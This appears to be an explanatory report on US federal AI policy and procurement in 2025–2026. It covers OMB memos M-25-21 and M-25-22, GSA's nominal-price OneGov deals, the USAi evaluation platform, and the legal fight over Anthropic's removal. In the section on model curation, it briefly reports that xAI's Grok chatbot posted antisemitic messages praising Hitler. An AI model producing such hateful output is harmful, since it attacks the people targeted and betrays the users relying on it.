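# How US federal agencies adopted AI in 2025 under OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22

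## What the two memos and the AI Action Plan told agencies to do

On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies, sent agency heads two memos on artificial intelligence (AI). M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-25-22 also assigned some work to the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates and runs shared purchasing for the federal government. In July, the White House released an AI Action Plan, which includes a short chapter on speeding up AI adoption in government.

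An OMB memo is an order inside the executive branch that binds only agencies, including independent regulators. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), disclaims any rights or obligations for the public, so a person whose benefit claim an AI system wrongly rejects has no legal claim under the memo itself. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) explains that to bind contractors, the government typically has to write provisions into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its general purchasing code, or into an agency's own rules. Congress required OMB to issue guidance on AI use in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and on AI contracts in the Advancing American AI Act, so a new administration can rewrite that guidance but cannot easily eliminate it.

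### From Executive Order 14179 to the memos

The Biden administration had issued two earlier memos on AI: M-24-10, on its use, in March 2024, and M-24-18, on buying it, that September. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind them at the start of his second term, but the memos stayed in effect. Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, 2025 and printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave OMB 60 days to revise both memos "as necessary" and the President's advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. OMB took 70 days and replaced both memos outright. The plan came out on July 23, after 181 days.

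The old rules had barely begun to operate when OMB rescinded them. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, four months earlier, to put M-24-10's safeguards in place. M-24-18 had applied to ordinary new AI contracts for only eleven days, starting with solicitations issued on March 23, 2025. Any comparison of the old and new rules therefore has to rely mostly on their texts.

### Using AI: M-25-21

M-25-21 required every agency to retain or designate a Chief AI Officer, who promotes AI use and oversees compliance with the rules on it. The 24 large departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act agencies) also had to convene an AI governance board, chaired by an official at deputy-secretary level, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. OMB had to convene a Chief AI Officer Council to coordinate across agencies.

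Under M-25-21, only CFO Act agencies must publish an AI strategy, a plan for expanding their use of AI. The strategy should list their most important current and planned uses, assess their AI maturity, and explain how they will address gaps in infrastructure, data, staff and purchasing. Every agency must produce either a compliance plan explaining how it will meet the memo's requirements or a written determination that it does not use or expect to use covered AI. Agencies must repeat this every two years until 2036. They must also publish a use case inventory, a list of their AI uses, at least once a year.

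Under the memo, agencies "must" revisit their policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy, but "should" develop a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, with safeguards and oversight. The summary table lists both as actions due on the same day, so the generative AI policy looks more binding there than in the text.

The heaviest duty concerns high-impact AI. For these uses agencies must apply seven minimum practices, among them testing before deployment and a written impact assessment, or stop using the AI. Everything turns on which uses count. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and that step has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

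- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information.

A use is therefore high-impact if it has a serious effect and the AI plays a large enough role in producing that effect, even if a human signs off on the decision. Vought added fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers for risk, detecting benefit fraud, and hiring and firing federal employees. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. For example, a tool that flags possibly fraudulent claims is presumed high-impact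 unless the agency documents that its flags are not a principal basis for any decision with a serious effect.

The two memos word the test differently. M-25-21 uses the phrase "a principal basis", but a footnote in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) uses "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a contracting officer who read only M-25-22 could apply a narrower test than the one that binds the programme office.

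M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, or basic and applied research unless the research aims at an AI application for the agency. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards for high-impact AI, publish inventories or list their most important AI uses in a strategy, but they must still meet other requirements, such as naming a Chief AI Officer. The Department of Defense does not have to inventory its individual uses or list the most important ones in its strategy, but outside national security systems it has no general exemption from the safeguards.

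### Buying AI: M-25-22

M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025. It applies to an existing contract only when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend it after that date. The memo does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI bought as part of a national security system. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally while doing other work.

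Within that scope, agencies must test what vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before they award a contract. Vought suggested that they consider building test environments on their own networks. After the award, any independent evaluation must use data that the agency has defined. The vendor should not have access to that data, because it could then tune the product to pass the test.

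Contracts must also contain terms against vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier that makes switching too costly. Suitable terms include knowledge transfer, portable data and models, government rights to code produced under the contract, and transparent pricing. In a footnote, Vought also listed vendor practices that agencies may reward when they compare bids, including uniform public prices and no exclusive discounts. The footnote is relevant to the nominal prices that GSA later negotiated under its OneGov programme.

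Agencies are to ensure that contracts permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, and the outputs based on it, to train commercial AI without explicit consent. This limit is less absolute than it looks, because the prohibition appears in a list of things that agency processes "should address". The contract itself must contain a term on government data that is consistent with the agency's process.

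Both memos say it is US policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, "consistent with applicable law", but neither sets a quota or a test for what counts as American.

Both memos count their deadlines in days from April 3, 2025. As calendar dates they run as follows.

| Date | Day | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 | 60 | Every agency | Retain or designate a Chief AI Officer |
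| July 2, 2025 | 90 | CFO Act agencies; OMB | Convene a governance board; convene the Chief AI Officer Council |
| July 12, 2025 | 100 | GSA | Plan the release of public guides to buying AI |
| September 30, 2025 | 180 | CFO Act agencies; every agency | Publish an AI strategy; publish a compliance plan and apply M-25-22 to new solicitations |
| October 20, 2025 | 200 | GSA; every agency | Open an internal repository of purchasing tools; set a standard process for data ownership and intellectual property |
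| December 29, 2025 | 270 | Every agency | Update IT, data, cybersecurity, privacy and purchasing policies; write a generative AI policy ("should") |
| April 3, 2026 | 365 | Every agency outside the intelligence community | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it |

Some sources give other dates. Brookings dated the memos April 15 and so put the last deadline at April 15, 2026, twelve days after the actual one.

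### What OMB kept from the Biden rules and what it changed

Most of the governance requirements in M-25-21 come from its predecessor. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) had already required Chief AI Officers, governance bodies, an interagency council, strategies, compliance plans and inventories. It also contained the "principal basis" test and the rule that an agency must stop using AI that fails the safeguards.

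M-25-21 differs from its predecessor, M-24-10, mainly in its safeguards. M-24-10 had two risk categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Nine practices applied to both, and six more applied to rights-impacting AI. OMB merged the categories into one and reduced the fifteen practices to seven. Much of the reduction came from combining practices; independent review, for example, became part of the impact assessment. But OMB also dropped several duties towards the public. M-24-10 required agencies to give people reasonable notice when a service they were using relied on AI in either category, to tell them when AI contributed to a decision against them, and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. Agencies also had to check rights-impacting systems for significant differences in performance across demographic groups. M-25-21 has no general duty of notice or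 opt-out and no such group-by-group check. OMB kept human review and appeal "when appropriate", and it still asks agencies to look for unlawful discrimination.

M-25-21 adds an exemption from the minimum practices for pilots. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer must certify and track it, participants must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of participants or months. Young's earlier memo encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but its exemption for tests covered only controlled conditions, not real-world use.

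M-25-21 also changed who may decide that a presumptively risky use is not risky. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer, who passes it to OMB on request. However, the memo's closing table inconsistently lists determinations among the things agencies report to OMB directly. The agency must still publish a summary.

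*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) had already recommended, as a best practice, much the same ban on training with agency data that M-25-22 contains, although Brookings presented the ban as a departure. M-25-22 does drop two of the earlier memo's requirements. Agencies no longer have to seek contract terms under which vendors disclose serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours, and vendors of general-purpose generative AI no longer have to mark realistic synthetic images, audio and video as AI-made. M-24-18 also applied to existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, whereas M-25-22 does not apply to existing contracts until they are renewed.

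The memos were less new than the White House's *Fact Sheet* claimed. It announced a fundamental shift, with Chief AI Officers recast as "change agents and AI advocates", but M-24-10 had already told them to advocate the benefits of AI. Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change" and expected agencies' earlier investment in staff and oversight to keep its value.

In *Who Governs Government AI?*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) interpreted the same text as transferring discretion to agencies that differ widely in their capacity to use it. Some Chief AI Officers are career officials with technical staff, while others hold the post alongside unrelated jobs. In Langevin's view, well-funded agencies can build their own safeguards, but small ones whose tools affect vulnerable people may not be able to. Langevin acknowledged that the weakness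 predates M-25-21, citing a 2023 study in which fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under key federal AI authorities could be verified.

Waivers are written decisions by which a Chief AI Officer excuses one AI use from one or more minimum practices. Young's earlier memo, M-24-10, already allowed them where compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment" and required agencies to publish a summary of each. Langevin was therefore wrong to cite that ground for waivers as evidence that M-25-21 is more permissive, and Brookings was wrong to credit M-25-21 with newly requiring disclosure. Otherwise, Brookings is right about the institutions. Langevin is more persuasive on the safeguards, which were loosened by the pilot exemption and the removal of the notice and opt-out duties. Whether discretion led to uneven protection depends on how agencies acted, which can't be determined from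 the memo's wording.

### What the Action Plan added

The Action Plan has a different status. Its chapter on government adoption, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, contains six "Recommended Policy Actions" and no deadlines:

- make the Chief AI Officer Council the main venue for coordination on AI adoption;
- lend AI specialists between agencies through a talent exchange;
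- create an AI procurement toolbox, run by GSA with OMB, from which any agency could choose among several models;
- set up a programme with GSA to transfer AI capabilities and use cases quickly between agencies;
- mandate that agencies give all employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models access to them, with training, as far as practicable;
- bring together a group of agencies that serve the public to pilot AI in those services.

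The first item added little, because M-25-21 had already made the council the primary body for coordination. The toolbox and staff access went well beyond the memos. M-25-22 called for GSA to provide guides and a repository of contract language and negotiated costs, which help agencies run their own purchases, while the toolbox would give agencies access to the models themselves. Neither memo requires agencies to give employees a language model. The plan recommends a mandate to do so, without naming who should issue it. GSA still acted on the plan's priorities and presented its testing platform, USAi, as direct support for them.

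Another of the plan's recommendations became binding on agencies through an executive order and an OMB memo. The plan proposed that the government contract only with developers whose language models are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", and President Trump signed an executive order to that effect the day the plan appeared. On December 11, 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out how agencies must carry out the order. The memo requires them to hold the models they buy to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal rules. M-26-04 did not replace the April memos. In a May 2026 letter on the new principles, the Department of Energy (2026) still cited M-25-21 and M-25-22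 and described M-26-04 as a follow-up.

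## Buying AI at nominal prices through OneGov

GSA made its best-known AI deals in August 2025, after the Action Plan appeared and before M-25-22 began to apply. The deals are part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates one set of terms with a technology company for the whole government. By the end of that month, executive agencies could get ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for $1 or less each.

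### From the schedule to the first agreements

On August 5, GSA announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies can order. According to *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a Government Accountability Office ruling on a complaint about the OpenAI deal, GSA had already added ChatGPT in June 2024 to the schedule contract of Carahsoft, a reseller that offers products from more than 300 companies.

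On August 6, GSA offered every participating federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, at a new price of $1 for one year, with unlimited use of advanced models for an additional 60 days. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described the offer more narrowly, as one for the executive branch. GSA modified the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract rather than signing a new one.

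Anthropic followed on August 12. Under the terms GSA announced, agencies paid $1 for up to a year of both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. Claude for Government can handle sensitive unclassified work at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for agency use. The offer extended to all three branches, but Congress and the courts had to approve it themselves and buy through their own contracts.

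On August 21, GSA announced a deal with Google that gave federal agencies Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. The suite included enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, ready-made AI agents, and a way for employees to build their own agents. FedScoop reported that the price covered one year. GSA described the offer as "valid through 2026", but Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* later advertised it only until September 30, 2026. An agency that wanted all three companies' products paid $2.47.

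Other companies joined OneGov. GSA said xAI's 18-month agreement was the longest OneGov AI agreement up to then, and SlashGear's *US Government Sign Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reported that Meta charged nothing. The Perplexity terms below come from GSA's purchasing page *Buy SI*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI. According to GSA's announcement, the Amazon agreement offers savings on cloud services in general rather than a nominal price for a chatbot.

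| Company | Product | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency, until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency, until March 2027 |
| Meta | AI services | No charge |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Promotional price of $1 or less |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services, modernisation and training | Up to $1 billion in savings, through December 31, 2028 |

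### What the savings figure measures

A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user per year on the schedule. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000. Under the OpenAI deal, each agency paid $1 for all its users.

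By September 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that had "expanded access" to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That comes to about $400 per employee, but GSA did not state what it assumed agencies would otherwise have paid.

Buying a $191 ChatGPT subscription for all 3.5 million employees would have cost about $669 million, less than half of the claimed saving. GSA must therefore have used higher prices, counted several products for the same employee, covered more than one year, or included other savings. Any of these could be defensible, but outsiders cannot check the total without knowing which GSA chose.

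The number of employees is also a problem, because it counts everyone with access to the tools, whether or not they use them. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offerings, which had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), which reported those figures, also quoted OpenAI as saying it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. Even if all of them had been federal employees, their subscriptions would have cost about $191 million at the old price.

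A discount saves money only on things the buyer would otherwise have bought. Agencies probably would not have paid full price for tools that many of their employees did not use. The $1.4 billion is better understood as an estimate of the commercial value of their access than as a fall in their spending.

### Trial offers and dependence

GSA argued mainly that the deals let agencies experiment. Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of its Federal Acquisition Service, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". At a forum in August 2026, a NASA procurement official said OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Smeltzer said at the same event that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, which suggests that the offers gave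 at least some buyers more bargaining power.

GSA also tried to keep agencies from depending on a single supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that GSA kept the agreements short to prevent one model from dominating, and MeriTalk quoted officials who wanted agencies to avoid "OEM creep", the gradual spread of one manufacturer's products through their systems. Because several companies offered nominal prices at once, an agency could compare their products for a few dollars.

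Ask Sage, a small company that sells generative AI products to government, made the first formal objection on August 15, 2025, when it filed protests with GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained of "one-year deals with no clear understanding of year two" (*Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Washington Technology, 2025). He argued that the deals would lock agencies in, got around competition requirements, and broke rules requiring the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products. Ask Sage also objected that ChatGPT Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation and that GSA had gone through a reseller, although OneGov was supposed to favour direct agreements with manufacturers.

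GAO dismissed both protests on December 18, 2025 without deciding whether the claims about lock-in and competition were true. It generally does not review changes to a contract already awarded, and the $1 price was such a change. GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can invoke it. Ask Sage was a supplier to Carahsoft, which had sold Ask Sage's products under the same schedule contract since September 2024. GAO accepted that the deal might hurt Ask Sage's sales but held that a supplier's losses did not give it the right to protest.

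Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argued that agencies could become dependent on a tool even if the deals did not create technical lock-in, where data or software will work with only one product. She was concerned that employees build projects and habits around a tool, so switching would disrupt months of work. FedScoop reported that she also pointed to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's warning about "buying-in", which is when a seller bids below cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later price rises or follow-on contracts. In her view, "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

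These arguments concern different kinds of competition. As GSA said, simultaneous offers from several large companies make it less likely that any one of them will dominate the government market. But they do little for smaller firms, which would struggle to match a price of $1 for an entire agency. GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). That business was (US)AI, a Maryland software firm separate from GSA's USAi platform. These facts don't show how many sales smaller rivals lost, but the $1 price gave agencies an obvious reason to try the large companies' products first.

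### How M-25-22 applies

GSA said in its announcements of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals that both supported M-25-22. But the memo's rules apply only to new solicitations and renewals from September 30, 2025. ChatGPT and Claude are the kind of product the memo covers, because its exclusion for common commercial products does not apply to software whose primary purpose is AI.

It is less clear how the memo applies to later orders from the schedule, and this paragraph offers an interpretation of its wording, not an OMB ruling. When GSA changes a price in Carahsoft's contract, it neither issues a solicitation nor exercises an option, so the change alone probably does not trigger the memo, even after September 30, 2025. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines a solicitation as any request for offers or quotations, so an agency that asks schedule contractors for quotations after that date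 should apply M-25-22 to the resulting order. The memo should also apply when an agency exercises an option to keep a tool for another year.

M-25-22 may not apply to small orders, however. A $1 order is far below the value at which an agency must seek quotations from schedule contractors. If an agency simply placed the order, there was arguably no solicitation to trigger the memo. On this reading, the nominal price could have kept a purchase for an entire workforce outside the memo's rules against lock-in.

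The first-year deals only partly followed the practices that Vought's memo suggested rewarding. These include charging uniform public prices, offering no exclusive discounts, and avoiding bulk pricing and minimum spending, both of which can concentrate spending with one vendor. The OneGov prices were public and the same for every agency, and nothing in the announced terms stopped an agency from also buying a competitor's product. But a flat fee for any number of users works like an extreme bulk discount. Once an agency has paid its dollar, each additional user is free, while a rival that charges per user gets more expensive with each one. Vought's list only suggests criteria for comparing bids, so a deal that does poorly on it does not break the memo.

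The deals did worse on price transparency, which the memo names among the protections against lock-in. An agency could know what its first year would cost but be unable to budget for the second. In August 2026, weeks before the offers were due to end, Carahsoft's page on Gemini stated only that customers "must renew at a per user price". Its page on ChatGPT described price tiers based on the number of users, and its page on Claude gave no renewal terms.

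GSA's argument about experimentation fits M-25-22 better, but the memo tells agencies to test products before they award a contract. Under the $1 deals, agencies awarded the contract first and used it as the trial. This was a cheap way to learn about a product, but it also let a whole workforce come to rely on a tool before the agency had decided whether to pay for it.

### Prices after the first year

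OpenAI was the first of the three to agree to new terms. On September 10, 2026, GSA announced a 27-month agreement, due to start on October 1, that takes 50% off usage charges for ChatGPT models. OpenAI measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agencies have no platform fee or minimum commitment, and state, local and tribal governments can also buy under the agreement. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported that OpenAI was waiving its usual fee of $15 per user per month.

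At half price, the $191 that a subscription cost before OneGov would buy about $382 worth of tokens a year at list price, or roughly $32 a month. An agency pays more than it did under the subscription only if its employees average more use than that. But almost any regular use costs far more than $1 per agency.

Anthropic did something similar. It extended its $1 offer to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On October 27, GSA, which had earlier removed Anthropic and then readmitted it, announced a 40% discount on tokens with no minimum purchase. The discount runs until January 2029 and is also open to state and local governments.

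Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimated that the discount would save the government $1 billion. If that figure compares the discounted price with the list price, the government would have to use Claude services with a list price of $2.5 billion and pay $1.5 billion for them. Because savings from a percentage discount grow with spending, a larger reported figure may only mean that the government spent more.

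Google extended its nominal price in September and again in November, and agencies can now buy Gemini for $0.47 until February 28, 2027, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The xAI and Perplexity offers are still in their first terms.

These renewals only partly support Tillipman's prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic ended their nominal prices after about a year, as critics had expected, and Smeltzer had warned that prices would "eventually increase". But GSA obtained large discounts without minimum spending, and an agency unhappy with the new charges could switch to Gemini for 47 cents. A better test of dependence would be whether agencies switched or cut back once they had to pay for what they used. Neither GSA nor the companies have published figures on that, or on what agencies have spent since the first offers ended.

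The new pricing also makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cited a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at the research firm Forrester noted that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA now advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. A percentage discount also does not fix the price, since the vendor may be able to change the list price.

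Use was growing when the charges changed. Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude, and that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. It did not publish the starting point, so the growth rate doesn't show how many federal employees use Claude. GSA may soon have better data on ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's listing, OpenAI must give GSA figures on use and savings, and the two organisations will review progress after one year.

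## Testing models on USAi and deciding which ones agencies may use

USAi, which GSA opened on August 14, 2025, lets agencies compare several companies' models before ordering any of them. With the $1 offers, an agency found out whether a product was useful after ordering it. GSA developed USAi from GSAi, a chatbot it had given its own employees in March 2025. At launch, USAi offered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

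### How agencies use the platform

USAi has three parts, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). Employees get a chatbot that can answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Developers can connect the models to an agency's own software, for example to process a large batch of records. Administrators have a console where they can compare models on standard tests or tests they write themselves, and decide who may use which model.

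Dashboards show administrators how often employees use each model, what kinds of tasks they use it for, and how many tokens they consume. An agency can use these figures to decide how to pay for AI later. For example, a flat subscription at $191 a year, which ChatGPT Enterprise once cost, saves money only if the employee would otherwise use more than $191 worth of tokens. Zach Whitman, GSA's Chief AI Officer, told MeriTalk in May 2026 that agencies should pay for what they consume because the gap between heavy and light users was wide. Whitman also said that "fundamentally, we don't know" what the return is from giving every employee a chatbot.

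Whitman also said that the data an agency enters on USAi stays private to that agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA sees which agencies use the tools, what they use them for, how many users they have and what effect the tools have. Whitman's assurance concerns what GSA can see, while M-25-22 separately limits vendors' use of agency data for training.

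More than 20 agencies had joined USAi by December 2025, despite a 43-day government shutdown that autumn, and more than 25 had joined by June 2026. GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, then announced plans for a large expansion by the end of the year, but published figures for its size differ. MeriTalk reports 60 additional agencies, while *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) gives 16 and cites MeriTalk as its source. One of the figures is presumably a mistake.

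The number of agencies on USAi is a poor guide to how many people use it. Government Executive reported in May 2026 that "several thousand" federal employees had used it since launch. By then, OneGov had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million.

USAi was free for its first year, but in September 2026 GSA began charging a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". GSA gave no amounts when asked for details (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Ryan Palmer, GSA's lead architect for AI, argued that agencies still save months because GSA does the "boring" work of buying, testing and authorising the tools. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Palmer also described a move from small pilots to broader "operational use". Agencies that keep USAi for everyday work will depend on GSA's choice of models for much longer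 than they would in a trial.

### What a USAi trial, FedRAMP and an agency's own test can show

An agency that wants to use a model may have three kinds of evidence about it, and they answer different questions.

| Check | Who does it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on USAi | GSA before listing, then the agency's staff | How models compare on general safety and performance, and whether employees find them useful | How often a model will go wrong in a particular government process |
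| FedRAMP authorisation | The FedRAMP programme | Whether a cloud service protects data well enough for a given level of sensitivity | Whether the model's answers are accurate or fair |
| Test for a particular use | The agency | How well the AI does one job with the agency's own data and staff | How it will do another job, or the same job after the vendor changes the model |

GSA runs three evaluations before it lists a model on USAi. Officials described them in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. The first tests safety, including whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail. Administrators can see GSA's results and decide how much weight to give cost, speed, ease of use or sensitivity to bias.

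FedRAMP deals with security. In 2025 it gave priority to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and dropped the rule that companies need an agency sponsor before applying. GSA expected the first three authorisations on this route in January 2026, all at the "Low" level (*AI in Action*, 2025). That level is for systems where a breach would do limited harm, so it would not justify entering sensitive material. An agency must still give its own authority to operate before it uses a service.

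Some people in the field see that last step as an obstacle. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at the Department of Defense, complained in GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* that chief information officers were "dragging their feet", and he welcomed USAi as a way to bypass them. This is a good argument for letting employees try a chatbot on harmless material, but a poor one for using a model for decisions about people, where the delay may be needed to find out whether the model works.

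Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to flag suspicious claims. Tests on USAi might show that one model reads claim forms better than others, and FedRAMP authorisation might show that the service can hold claimants' data safely. But the agency would still have to test the model on its own past claims to find out how many honest claimants the model would flag. M-25-21 requires this testing if the use is high-impact.

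In 2026, GSA announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that could narrow the gap between general tests and real work. CAISI is to supply tools and methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on testing in real federal workflows. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. A small agency without its own evaluation staff stands to gain most from these, but it would still have to run the test on its own use case.

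### Who chooses the models

A GSA official told FedScoop at the launch that the agency would act as a "curator of sorts", focusing mainly on American-made models. GSA had considered up to six more companies for the launch, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Mistral AI, Stability AI and Elon Musk's xAI. The focus on American models may explain why the four companies based outside the United States were missing, but it can't explain the absence of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

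In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. In late August, the consumer group Public Citizen and allied organisations asked OMB to keep it out of government, arguing that it did not meet the administration's own requirement that models be truthful and neutral. But GSA signed a OneGov agreement for Grok the following month. A OneGov agreement sets a price and terms of sale. GSA separately uses three evaluations to decide whether a model may appear on USAi, so a OneGov offer is not evidence that a model passed them.

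### Anthropic's removal and return

GSA's power to curate mattered most in February 2026, when it removed Anthropic's models for reasons unrelated to any test.

The dispute began at the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, whose terms ruled out using Claude for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

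On February 27, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, citing the president's directive. GSA also ended its OneGov agreement with the company, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*.

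The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives by trying to force its corporate policies on the military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no private company would "dictate the terms of our national security". Anthropic replied that the government was retaliating against it for speaking about the ethical use of its technology, which violated the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary agency action. The company also argued that the law on supply chain risk could apply only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, found the legal basis unclear and noted that the government did not appear to be using its ordinary procedure for barring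 contractors.

Agencies were already using Claude. Axios found that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could query it and that the Office of Personnel Management had listed a pilot. It also found that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had just used it to plan a drive on Mars. The president's order gave agencies six months to phase Claude out, but Treasury, State and HHS began to drop it within days, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*.

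HHS employees still had ChatGPT and Gemini, so losing Claude probably made little difference for everyday chat, which supports GSA's policy of offering several companies' products. A laboratory that had built a project around Claude would have had more work to redo. M-25-22's terms on portable data and models were written to protect agencies from a vendor that raises its prices, but they are just as useful when the government removes a vendor.

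On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which pauses a policy while a case continues. Lin did not order any agency to use Claude. She wrote that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", whereas the wider measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). GSA then withdrew its removal notice and said it would restore the arrangements that existed before February 27, offering Anthropic's models again in its own chat tool, in its services for other agencies and on the schedule.

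In late August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the merits, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires (MLex, *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules*, 2026). But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon order made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

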